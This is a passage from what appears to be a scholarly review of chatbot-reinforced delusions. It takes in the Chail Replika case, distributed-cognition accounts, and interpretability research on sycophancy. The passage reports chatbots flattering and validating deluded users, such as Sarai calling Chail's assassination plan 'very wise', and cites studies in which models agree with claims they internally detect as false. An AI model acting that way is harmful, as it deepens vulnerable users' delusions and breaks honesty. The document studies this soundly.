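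This can't be right as a general claim about correction. People can learn from a bank statement that they have less money than they thought, even though the statement has nothing at stake. Having nothing at stake can even make a source more credible, because it has no motive to mislead. The claim is more plausible for users who want a companion's approval and have stopped caring about information. But those users would experience leaving as a loss, so we might expect them to take a refusal personally. Brosnahan and Lipińska can reply that the user blames the company's rules and not the companion, as in their example. That may well happen, but if users can explain away every objection this way, it is hard to see what difference it makes that the companion has nothing at stake.

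The London case also suggests that having a lot to lose can make a person more likely to accept a false belief. The son doubted his mother's story until he saw how upset she was. He had a great deal to lose by disagreeing with her, and this seems to have drawn him in.

A simpler explanation of why a chatbot's pushback fails is that the chatbot gives way. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to reverse their positions too readily when users challenge them, and that a dissatisfied user can issue new instructions or start a new conversation. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre has read the chat logs of people who became deluded while using chatbots. Pierre's *Psychology Today* column *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause “Digital Folie à Deux”* (2026) lists pushing back against safety restrictions among the things such users do. Some of these chatbots presumably objected at first and then stopped.

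The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the trouble is that chatbots give way, developers could reduce it by training them to keep disagreeing. This fits the recommendations of Dohnány and colleagues, who want companies to test for sycophancy and adjust a chatbot's safeguards when a user shows signs of vulnerability. But if the trouble is that nothing is at stake, a firmer chatbot would be just as easy to ignore. Brosnahan and Lipińska favour interruptions and limits that make the user see the system as an artefact again, and they want doctors to help patients back into relationships with other people, not only correct their mistakes. They warn that correction alone can make things worse by threatening something the patient values without offering a replacement. An experiment could compare two chatbots, one that keeps disagreeing and one that disagrees at first and then yields.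 If persistent disagreement weakened users' convictions, that would count against the claim about stakes.

### Digital folie à deux

Hudon and Stip, psychiatrists at the Université de Montréal, use a related phrase, "digital folie à deux", for an illusion in which the chatbot is a "passive reinforcing partner". They credit the idea to Dohnány and colleagues and add a psychological explanation. Some people with psychosis read too much intention into what others do. They may attribute empathy or motives to a chatbot, and its agreeable replies then seem to prove them right. Hudon and Stip offer this as a guide for research and make no claim about causes.

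Their word "passive" puts the chatbot in the secondary's position, which reverses the usual comparison. This fits a user who arrives with a delusion and finds agreement, but not one whose delusion includes ideas that first appeared in the chatbot's replies.

Pierre uses the same phrase but sees no clear primary or secondary party in the chatbot cases. He contrasts them with a mother and her ten-year-old son, whom he saw during his training. Both were in hospital with paranoid delusions. The mother, who had schizophrenia, justified hers by her own inner experiences. The boy had few other social contacts, showed no real symptoms of mental illness, and was repeating what she had told him. The influence there went one way, whereas in the chat logs Pierre sees user and chatbot building the delusion together through "mutual encouragement".

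This is first-hand evidence, and it points to an arrangement that psychiatrists already find hard to classify between people. A theory based on the relationship can account for it even if nobody knows who started the delusion. Logs are limited evidence, though, because mutual encouragement looks much the same in text whether the user was sane or already psychotic when the conversation began. The logs that reach a psychiatrist are also likely to come from people for whom things went badly.

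A chat transcript can leave out other possible causes of psychosis. *“You’re Not Crazy”* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who developed delusions for the first time during immersive chatbot use. Three months later, she was still using chatbots immersively and became psychotic again. But by then she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic and resumed prescription stimulants, so the relapse can't be attributed to the chatbot alone.

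### Newspapers and diaries

If isolation, trust and steady confirmation are enough for a folie à deux, the term covers far too many cases. A lonely man might read one partisan newspaper daily for twenty years and find his suspicions confirmed on most of its pages. A diary would confirm them even more reliably, since it contains only what he wrote. Nobody would diagnose the man and his newspaper with a shared delusion. The two-believer view rules out such cases by requiring a deluded inducer, and the relationship view needs some other way to do so.

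Its defenders answer that a chatbot replies, adapts to the user, and can seem like a companion. Dohnány and colleagues say that chatbots' companion-like behaviour and human-like design set them apart from social media and "polarised news media". Pierre makes a similar contrast with online echo chambers, which select material to suit a user but do not address the user as a friend or romantic partner. Brosnahan and Lipińska build the requirement into their definition, since the system has to be "responsive". The features look like this when applied to other sources:

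| Source | Does it reply? | Does it adapt to one person? | Can it seem like a companion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan newspaper | No | No | Rarely |
| Private diary | No | Only as its owner writes it | Sometimes |
| Social media feed | Other users may | Yes, by selecting posts | Rarely |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes, by writing new text | Often |
| Relative at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single feature is enough, since a feed also adapts to its user, and some people write to their diaries as they would to a friend. But a chatbot both replies and adapts, and in this respect it is closer to a relative at home than to anything a person could read. A newspaper can report that crime is rising, but it won't tell a man that his neighbours have been moving his bins to send him a message. A chatbot can discuss the bins with him, respond to his objections, and suggest what the message might be.

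The companion condition is less secure because it depends on how the user sees the source. A person with psychosis may be convinced that a television presenter is speaking to him personally, and the television would then seem like a companion too. Defenders therefore need to require real replies as well as the impression of a relationship. This rules out the television, the newspaper and the diary, which makes the term narrow enough to be useful.

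This view still counts some unexpected pairs as cases of folie à deux. A carer may agree with a confused patient's stories to avoid upsetting him, and answer every new worry, without believing any of it. If the patient is isolated and trusts her, they meet all the conditions for a folie à deux with one believer. A defender of the view could accept this, and perhaps should, because the carer's agreement might help to keep the delusion going. But psychiatrists have not traditionally diagnosed folie à deux in such cases, so accepting it means changing the concept for people as well as extending it to machines.

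One advantage of the relationship view is that a doctor can ask the patient about the relationship without having to settle whether the chatbot believes anything. *Technological folie à deux* suggests questions about whether the patient regards the chatbot as a tool or a companion, whether it has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, and whether the patient could live without it.

It is less certain that companionship is what changes people's minds. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes users more open to its influence. In a study they cite, which used general knowledge questions, the shift in people's beliefs was more closely linked to how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than to how conscious they thought it was. General knowledge is very different from a fear of one's neighbours, so companionship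 may still matter for delusions. But Dohnány and colleagues suggest that, across the wider population, chatbots may come to influence people more by seeming impartial and well informed. A user who trusts a chatbot for those reasons is treating it more like an encyclopedia than a relative, so the comparison with folie à deux is much weaker for that user.

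## The view that there is one deluded mind and a tool

Some writers think everyone in the reported cases was using the chatbot as a tool, like an encyclopedia. On their view, only the user has a delusion. The chatbot plays a part in how the user forms and keeps the delusion, but nobody else shares it, and the user did not get it from anyone.

The philosopher Lucy Osler, who co-wrote *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, gives the most detailed version of this view in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). She argues that people can have "distributed delusions", false beliefs that arise in the interaction between a person and an AI system. Other writers are more sceptical and regard chatbots as the latest of many machines to appear in people's delusions.

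### Otto's notebook

Osler starts from distributed cognition, a family of theories according to which thinking can include things outside the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known example in 1998. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is literally part of his memory.

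Later theorists dropped the idea that a tool must do the same job as some part of the brain. Actors at the Globe Theatre, for example, used the stage, props and plot diagrams to keep track of an enormous number of parts. They could hardly have managed without the stage, even though it is nothing like a memory.

Osler also treats distribution as a matter of degree. She takes from the philosopher Richard Heersmink a list of features that bind a tool more closely into someone's thinking:

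- how much information passes between person and tool, and of what kind
- how easily the person can reach it
- how long the arrangement lasts
- how far the person trusts it
- how far they use it without noticing it
- how easily they can interpret what it provides
- how closely it fits them personally
- how much it changes their thinking

Otto's notebook does well on all of these, while a metro map in a city he is visiting for a few days does badly. Nothing on the list requires the tool to believe anything or to be accurate, so a notebook full of wrong addresses could be just as much a part of Otto's memory.

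### Errors from the chatbot and errors from the user

Osler describes two ways this can go wrong with a chatbot. In one, the chatbot introduces the error. She imagines an Otto who has replaced his notebook with a chatbot that stores his past conversations. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, the list includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, and he searches Manhattan for it. If the chatbot also generates a picture of him there, he may start to remember the visit. Osler locates the error in Otto's remembering as well as in the chatbot's answer, because the chatbot is part of how he remembers.

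In the other, the user brings the false belief and the chatbot confirms it and builds on it. Osler gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother, reading up on Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. All of this could be sound advice, and a fact-checker might find no errors in it. More accurate chatbots would therefore help the imaginary Otto much more than they would help a user with a delusion about her mother.

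Otto's mistake is probably not a delusion in the psychiatric sense, since he would presumably give it up once a friend showed him a map. Osler acknowledges that she uses "delusion" and "hallucination" loosely, to cover beliefs and memories that no psychiatrist would diagnose. So her account is relevant to folie à deux mainly because of the cases in which the user brings the belief to the chatbot.

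### Chail and his Replika companion

Her main example of that kind is Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas morning 2021, police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December exchanging messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. He thought of himself as a Sith, one of the villains of the *Star Wars* films.

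Osler emphasises how readily the chatbot agreed with Chail. It told him that it was impressed he was an assassin and that his plan was "very wise". LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* reports that when he asked whether he would be able to do it, it replied, "Yes, you will." A human friend would probably have been alarmed, but Chail got what Osler calls "frictionless validation".

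The judge's findings make the chatbot's part look smaller. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He applied for police and army jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, before he joined Replika on 2 December.

The chatbot also resisted at times. When Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. A week later he asked how much of its love was a lie, and it said it was "a robot through and through". The next day it said their love was real. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard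 accepted this.

Osler bases her case on how accessible and personalised the chatbot was, how often Chail used it and how far he relied on its advice. The result is more mixed if one goes through Heersmink's whole list:

| Feature | Chail and Sarai | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | More than 5,000 messages | Strong |
| Access | An app on his phone | Strong |
| Duration | About three weeks | Weak |
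| Trust | He wrote that he had lied to nearly everyone except Sarai, but he doubted its love | Partial |
| Use without noticing the tool | He said it felt like talking to a real person, but he asked about its programming | Partial |
| Ease of interpretation | It replied in everyday English | Strong |
| Personal fit | He created the companion, and it responded to what he told it | Strong |
| Change in his thinking | The plan came first, but the hope of joining Sarai after death came later | Partial |

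The figure for messages comes from Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023), who reported for the BBC that Chail chatted with Sarai almost every night.

The chatbot probably helped to sustain two of the three beliefs to which Hilliard gave weight, but it helped to create only the other one. The three were that Chail's purpose in life was to avenge injustice, that he was or was becoming a Sith Lord called Darth Chailus, and that he could communicate through the chatbot with an entity he would rejoin after death. Chail had the plan for revenge before he was psychotic, and Hilliard held that the idea of killing the Queen was not itself a product of mental illness. Chail dated the Sith belief to about April. Only the third belief, about Sarai, involved the app, and even that was partly based on earlier experience. He had heard a female voice since childhood, and he came to think that the voice and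 the app were the same person.

The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Nigel Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought that Chail was not psychotic and knew he was talking to an AI, but that its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions. A chatbot can encourage a plan whether or not the person is deluded, and some of what Osler calls a distributed delusion may have been ordinary encouragement.

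### Cause or part?

Critics of the extended mind object that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Coffee may help a writer get through a difficult chapter, but it isn't part of the writer's thinking. A chatbot is a better candidate than coffee because it supplies information, but a newspaper also does that without being part of its reader's thinking.

One approach is to take the tool away. If Otto loses his notebook, he no longer knows where the museum is. Chail went into hospital after his arrest, presumably without the app. The three male figures he also saw disappeared within weeks, but he continued to experience Sarai until after he began antipsychotic medication, about two months after his arrest. By then, at least, the belief did not depend on the chatbot.

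This doesn't refute Osler. A chatbot could help someone build a belief that later persists without it, and the childhood voice might also explain why Sarai stayed. But the evidence favours reading "distributed delusion" as distributed thinking rather than distributed belief. Osler writes that such delusions "span human agents and AI systems", which suggests that the belief is partly in the software, but elsewhere she says that the process of thinking is distributed. It is easier to accept that Chail did some of his thinking with the chatbot than that the chatbot held part of his belief, and a view with one deluded mind needs only the first claim. Osler adds that her discussion still offers some important lessons to readers who don't accept distributed cognition.

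Osler also speculates that Sarai made Chail more likely to act. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler remarked that none of the patients who thought they were generals tried to behave like one. Osler suggests that the chatbot's agreement may have made Chail's private world feel shared, and therefore something he could act on. The dates don't support this very well, since he had already bought a weapon and tried to find a firearm on the dark web. But he told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive, so the chatbot may have made him more willing to die.

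### Radio, television and the internet

Sceptics think the attention to chatbots exaggerates what is new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that patients have believed that the radio, the television and websites were sending them messages. Psychiatrists saw the radio as something the patient had built into an existing illness, not as something that had induced it.

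There is good historical evidence for this pattern. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews hospital records from Slovenia covering 1881 to 2000, in which delusions of outside influence and control became more common after people acquired radios and televisions. Some patients had delusions about the internet although they had never used it, which supports the sceptics even more. Nothing online can have persuaded these patients, so they must have picked up the idea from the culture around them.

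The largest recent study, *'The algorithm is hacked'* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), reviewed the records of 228 patients treated between 2016 and 2024 at a Los Angeles day programme for people with psychosis. Of the 201 with delusions, 104 mentioned new technology. Forty believed someone had hacked their phone, computer or wifi, and 21 believed in hidden cameras, microphones or similar devices. The odds that a patient had a technology delusion rose by about 15% a year.

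That trend is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 31% a year, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have asked about technology more often as they became aware of it. The paper also gives two different figures for the number of patients with technology delusions, 104 and 77. But the sceptical argument depends only on technology being common in delusions, which nobody doubts.

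The larger problem is that these studies record what delusions are *about*. Bokhari and colleagues describe a scheme by Flathers and colleagues that separates four roles a chatbot might have: triggering symptoms, making them worse, helping to write the delusional story, or being the subject of the delusion. The historical records mainly show radio and television as the subject. The dispute over chatbots concerns the other three roles, and a chatbot could have any of them in a delusion that isn't about technology. Bokhari and colleagues admit that their general approach is hard to disprove, because any new machine that appears in a delusion seems to confirm it.

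Being wrong about a television is also different from being wrong about a chatbot. One of the Los Angeles patients thought Instagram was responding to her thoughts in real time, and another found special messages in his Spotify playlists. Both wrongly thought something was addressing them. A chatbot user is right to think the replies respond to what she has written. If she is mistaken, it is about who or what is replying, or about whether the replies are true.

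Carlbring and Andersson largely concede this. "Books and films do not converse," they write, and they think a chatbot can more easily collude with a delusion (the clinical term for going along with one) because it does. They deny that the result is a new illness, and so does Osler. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, she and Nielsen borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" for the claim that delusions keep their form while their content changes. One can therefore accept the sceptics' history and still think that chatbots have more influence than radios did.

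### An echo chamber for one

Dohnány and colleagues' phrase "single-person echo chamber" fits the view that only one party is deluded. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who examined 17 reported cases with colleagues, similarly describes the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. In an ordinary echo chamber, members of a group hear their own opinions from each other, whereas here a single person hears them from software.

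Osler draws a similar contrast with cults, which she counts as delusions distributed among people. Someone has to find a cult and fit in with it, whereas a chatbot is already on the phone and tends to agree. In an interview quoted in Longreads' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), she said she does not carry "a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket", but does carry Claude. Unlike a cult member, a chatbot user may also be the only believer involved.

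Unlike an echo, a chatbot can add details of its own, and reported cases give examples. A 26-year-old woman came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself that she could unlock. Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) quotes a message in which ChatGPT told her that the door was "waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm". Unless she had already written about doors and rhythms, those details came from the chatbot. Chail wrote in his journal that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle, though he may have mentioned a castle first. The phrase is still accurate in one respect, because even with such additions the user hears from no independent witness.

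### A notebook that answers

Osler suggests that in earlier times Chail might have planned the attack in a journal. Chail did keep one, as a draft email, and he also told a horse in a field what he was going to do. In the journal he called himself "a delusional mad bastard" and asked who he thought he was. When he asked Sarai whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, it said it did not think so. Neither the journal nor the horse could have reassured him like that. The Dial's *The AI Accomplice* makes the related point that Sarai, unlike his diary, could have stopped him, and if his account to the police is right, one of its replies did.

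Osler says the chatbot is both a tool for thinking and a "quasi-Other", something that people experience as another person even if they know it isn't one. This matters because people use each other to check what is real. For example, when Osler hears a ringing, she asks her partner whether they hear it too. If they don't, it may be her tinnitus.

That check works because her partner can listen for the ringing too. A chatbot that agrees about the ringing is relying only on what she has told it, so its agreement adds no independent evidence. Nielsen and Osler call such exchanges "pseudo-intersubjective". They suggest that a user could undergo "existential drift", slipping gradually into a private reality while still feeling in touch with a shared one.

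A chatbot's lack of information about the user's life explains only some of its agreement. It has no way to check whether a user's mother has a vault in Switzerland, but the text language models learn from makes clear enough that the Sith are fictional. The problem with Sarai's replies about the Sith was more likely agreeableness than missing information.

The quasi-Other may bring back only the user's belief in a second party, and for many users it may not involve even a belief. People can grieve for a film character while knowing that she never existed, and Osler thinks a chatbot's approval can affect people in a similar way. Chail did come to believe in a second party, but at least some of the time he thought it was an angel reaching him through the app, which would make the software more like a telephone. That may be why being told that Sarai was a robot did not settle the matter for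 him.

In both cases the apparent person exists only in the user's experience, but the replies exist outside it. Chail did not write "Yes, you will", so he could not have found it in his journal. Someone who thinks there was only one deluded mind can accept this, but must then give up the comparison with Otto's notebook, which contained only what Otto had put there.

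## Whether a chatbot believes what it says when it agrees

Most writers who compare a chatbot with an inducer, and most of their critics, assume that the chatbot believes nothing. Some philosophers disagree, and since 2025 several research groups have looked inside language models to see what happens when they agree with a false claim. If a model sometimes believes the claims it endorses, some of the chatbot cases may have two believers.

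### How a model comes to agree

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The first stage of training uses an enormous amount of human writing to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the words people actually wrote become more probable. Learning facts helps with this, since "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is". But the data also include the writings of conspiracy theorists, and the model has to predict those too.

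Developers then tune the model on raters' choices between two replies. The survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that sycophancy is common in such preference data.

Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a user writes that his neighbours are moving his bins to send him a message, and the model has two possible replies, one that agrees and one that expresses doubt. Raters prefer the agreeable reply 60% of the time. The standard method gives each reply a score, called a reward, and sets the gap between the two rewards to the logarithm of the odds:

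- reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

Tuning then aims for probabilities that follow this rule:

- new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how close the tuned model has to stay to the original. A small β lets it move further. Suppose the agreeable reply started at 20% and the doubtful one at 80%, and β is 0.1. Counting the doubtful reply's reward as zero gives:

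- agreeable reply: 0.2 × exp(4.05) ≈ 11.5
- doubtful reply: 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8
- new probability of agreeing: 11.5 / (11.5 + 0.8) ≈ 93.5%

So a three-to-two preference has turned an unusual reply into the normal one. The size of this shift depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the same preference would have raised the probability of the agreeable reply only from 20% to about 27%.

The calculation has no term for truth or for what the model believes. Truth can affect the result only through the raters, who may reward accuracy when they can recognise it, but no rater can find out what a stranger's neighbours do with his bins. If the raters had preferred the doubtful reply by the same margin, the agreeable one would have fallen below 1%.

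In practice, tuning can fall well short of what the rule predicts. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tuned two small models against sycophancy with β set to 0.1. The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in one model, but only from 52% to 28% in the other.

The conversation itself also produces agreement. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions in which the user first said he believed a wrong answer was right. The models chose his answer 63.7% of the time on average, and every model chose it at least 46.6% of the time. Random guessing would have chosen it about a quarter of the time. Two of the models, OPT and Pythia, had no preference tuning, so raters cannot have taught them to agree.

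### Flattery, or taking the user's word?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the usual description of sycophancy as a bid for approval puts too much emphasis on the user. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic exam questions the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer when the sentence came from the user, but did so far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer was more likely to choose the source's.

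Shapira and colleagues also told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. A human flatterer would be expected to flatter less when the person being flattered wouldn't see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is a fault in a useful ability. A model ought to revise its answers when it gets new information, but it gives the user's unsupported word too much weight. The fault may be hard to remove without damaging the ability. Claude Opus 5 adopted far fewer of the user's suggestions than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted far fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources (27% against 98%). Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct.

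Preference tuning may still be partly responsible, since it could be one reason the model gives so much weight to what the user says. But the result affects the comparison with folie à deux, because a model that flatters a deluded user is like a carer who humours a patient without believing his stories, while a model that accepts what the user says as true is more like a secondary, who comes to believe the inducer.

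### Role-play and indifference to truth

A description of how a model produces its replies can't settle whether it believes them. People have beliefs, even though a complete account of the neurons in their brains would not contain the word "belief".

Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave the best-known account on which chatbots do not believe what they say. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. An actor who plays Othello has opinions of his own when he goes home, but on this account the chatbot has none, because it is role-play "all the way down". (Shanahan is also an author of *Technological folie à deux*, which adopts the same account.)

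The paper uses this idea to separate three ways in which a chatbot can produce a falsehood. It may make something up, play an honest character whose information is out of date, such as a well-informed person in 2018, or play a character who sets out to deceive. A sycophantic reply could also come from a character who finds the user's story convincing, or from one who privately doubts it and wants to be kind. The account can describe either, which makes it hard to test. If a model played the same convinced character in every conversation, and the character's opinions affected everything it wrote, it would be difficult to say what more the model would need in order to believe the story.

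Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, deny belief for a different reason. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter ignores it. Soft bullshit requires only this indifference, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Hicks and colleagues argue that programs like ChatGPT "cannot themselves be concerned with truth" and only produce text that looks as if it could be true.

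The preference calculation is indifferent to truth, since it would favour agreement whether the neighbours were guilty or innocent. But the trained model could still keep track of what is true, just as evolution, which doesn't select for truth itself, produced animals that keep track of where the food is. Researchers can investigate whether a model does this while it agrees with a user.

### Accounts that allow two holders

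Other philosophers are more willing to attribute beliefs, or something like them, to a chatbot. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that chatbots have quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's explanation that interpretivism defines belief itself in this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term, and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

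By this definition, a deluded user also has a quasi-belief, since people are interpretable in the same way. So a user and a chatbot could share a quasi-belief even if only the user has a belief in the full sense. This is a weak form of sharing, but it involves more than matching sentences.

Chalmers also suggests attributing each quasi-belief to a virtual entity that belongs to a single conversation and its memory, rather than to the model. The same model may be telling one user that his neighbours are plotting and another that neighbours rarely plot, so it would be odd to attribute both opinions to the model.

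Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and defend the "Whole Hog Thesis" that systems like ChatGPT understand, know, believe, want and intend things in the full sense. They reject arguments based on low-level computation, such as the claim that a model is "just" predicting words, as instances of the "Just an X" fallacy. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as placing ChatGPT "on par with humans" as a thinker and user of language. If they are right, a sycophantic reply could be sincere agreement or a lie, and one would have to ask which, as with a person.

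Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider two requirements for having a mind, which are internal representations of the world and a stable disposition to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for the first, but they find the evidence on the second inconclusive.

A representation need not be a belief. Someone who imagines a burglar represents a burglar without believing that one is there. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the standard of correctness for belief is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Preference tuning sets a different standard, which a false reply fully meets if it pleases the raters.

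Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn this worry into four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like:

- accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should be able to get right
- coherence: it fits together logically, so that a claim and its denial do not both come out true
- uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects
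- use: it affects what the model does

These conditions are matters of degree and don't concern consciousness. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute to deep disagreements about language and thought, which no experiment on a chatbot is likely to resolve. But when a model agrees with a claim, experiments can show whether it has a belief-like representation of that claim.

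### What happens inside a model that agrees

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers called activations. To find out how a model represents truth, researchers usually give it many true and false statements and look for a consistent difference between the activations for the two groups. A probe is a tool that uses this difference, called a direction, to score new statements.

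Wang and colleagues used a simpler technique on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They worked out which answer it would have given if it had stopped at each layer. Without an opinion from the user, the model began to favour the correct answer in the middle layers. With a wrong opinion, it moved towards the user's answer at about layer 19 and never strongly favoured the correct one. So this model doesn't seem to have settled on the right answer and then switched to the user's, although the paper's title says that truth is overridden. Wang and colleagues also copied late-layer activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it. This cut the model's sycophancy by 36%, so these late-layer activations help to cause the agreement.

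But being inclined to give an answer isn't the same as judging it to be true. An employee may plan from the start to tell the boss what she wants to hear, never be tempted to say anything else, and still know that it is false.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared how models agree with true claims and with false ones. In one example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) explains why this filter is needed. A model that doesn't know the answer may endorse a false claim out of ignorance, but sycophancy in the strict sense requires the model to know that the claim is false. Wang and colleagues did not filter their questions this way, so some of the agreement they measured may have been guesswork.

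In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, the directions for agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Vennemeyer and colleagues could also increase agreement with false claims without much affecting agreement with true ones. This suggests that sycophancy is more than an excessive habit of saying yes. The model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, even though it repeats the user's answer in both cases.

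Pandey's experiments on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another, suggest what that distinction does. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve open models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users' correct and incorrect opinions. The top heads in the two rankings had a median overlap of 67%. Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%.

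The heads had evidently been reducing agreement. Pandey concludes that these models detect the error in a false claim even when they agree with it. Later tuning seems to change how often they agree more than it changes this internal signal. The sycophancy rate fell from 39% to 3.5% between two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while most of the shared heads remained.

However, silencing the heads in Gemma hardly changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. Accuracy should have dropped if the heads contained all the model's information about which statements were false. That information must also exist elsewhere, and the heads may help the model use it when a user is pressing for agreement. Pandey uses "lying" only to mean a signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and does not claim that the model knows or intends anything.

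These findings suggest that models aren't completely indifferent to truth, at least for simple facts, but it is much less clear that they apply to delusions. The experiments used trivia, arithmetic and exam questions, on which a model has plenty of information. It has none about a particular man's neighbours, so it may have no "this is wrong" signal to override when it agrees with his claims about them. When Pandey tested opinions that have no correct answer, the model used many of the same attention heads, but the direction was nearly unrelated to the one for factual error. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the relationship varies by model, with factual and opinion sycophancy more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and more unified in Gemma 3 12B.

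Delusional conversations also involve other kinds of endorsement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorts sycophancy by what the model endorses, including users' distorted beliefs about themselves and false beliefs about the AI's feelings or its special connection with them. Chail's messages to Sarai contained both. A model that can detect a mistake in subtraction may have no comparable way to check a user's claim to a great destiny.

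### When the conversation changes what counts as true

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested something closer to the reported cases. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, and used a probe to measure which answer the model represented as factual.

Lampinen and colleagues first showed how a probe can mislead. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe then scored false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. It might have been tracking which answer was expected of the model rather than which was true. So they trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, to find a direction that stayed the same in both.

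They then replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The new probe's scores for general science questions hardly changed, but its scores for questions about chakras reversed. The answers changed as well:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
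| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A conversation about whether the AI was conscious had a similar effect on questions about consciousness. So the model's picture of one subject could be reversed without the model losing its general grasp of facts. Similarly, people with delusions can be sensible about everything else.

Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, nevertheless prefer to call this role-play. Their best evidence comes from a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The model's representations flipped back and forth as it took each part, which would be unlikely if it had sincerely changed its beliefs. The results were also similar whether the model had produced the conversation itself or the researchers had replayed somebody else's script. A science-fiction story had much less effect than a conversation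 in which the model appeared to have taken part.

The two-sided argument is a problem for Chalmers's proposal too. If the conversation holds the quasi-belief, then the quasi-belief in this one changed with every turn. But the proposal would work better for most chatbot users, who talk to one character. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and acknowledge that they did not show that these representations cause the answers.

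### How deeply a model can hold a false claim

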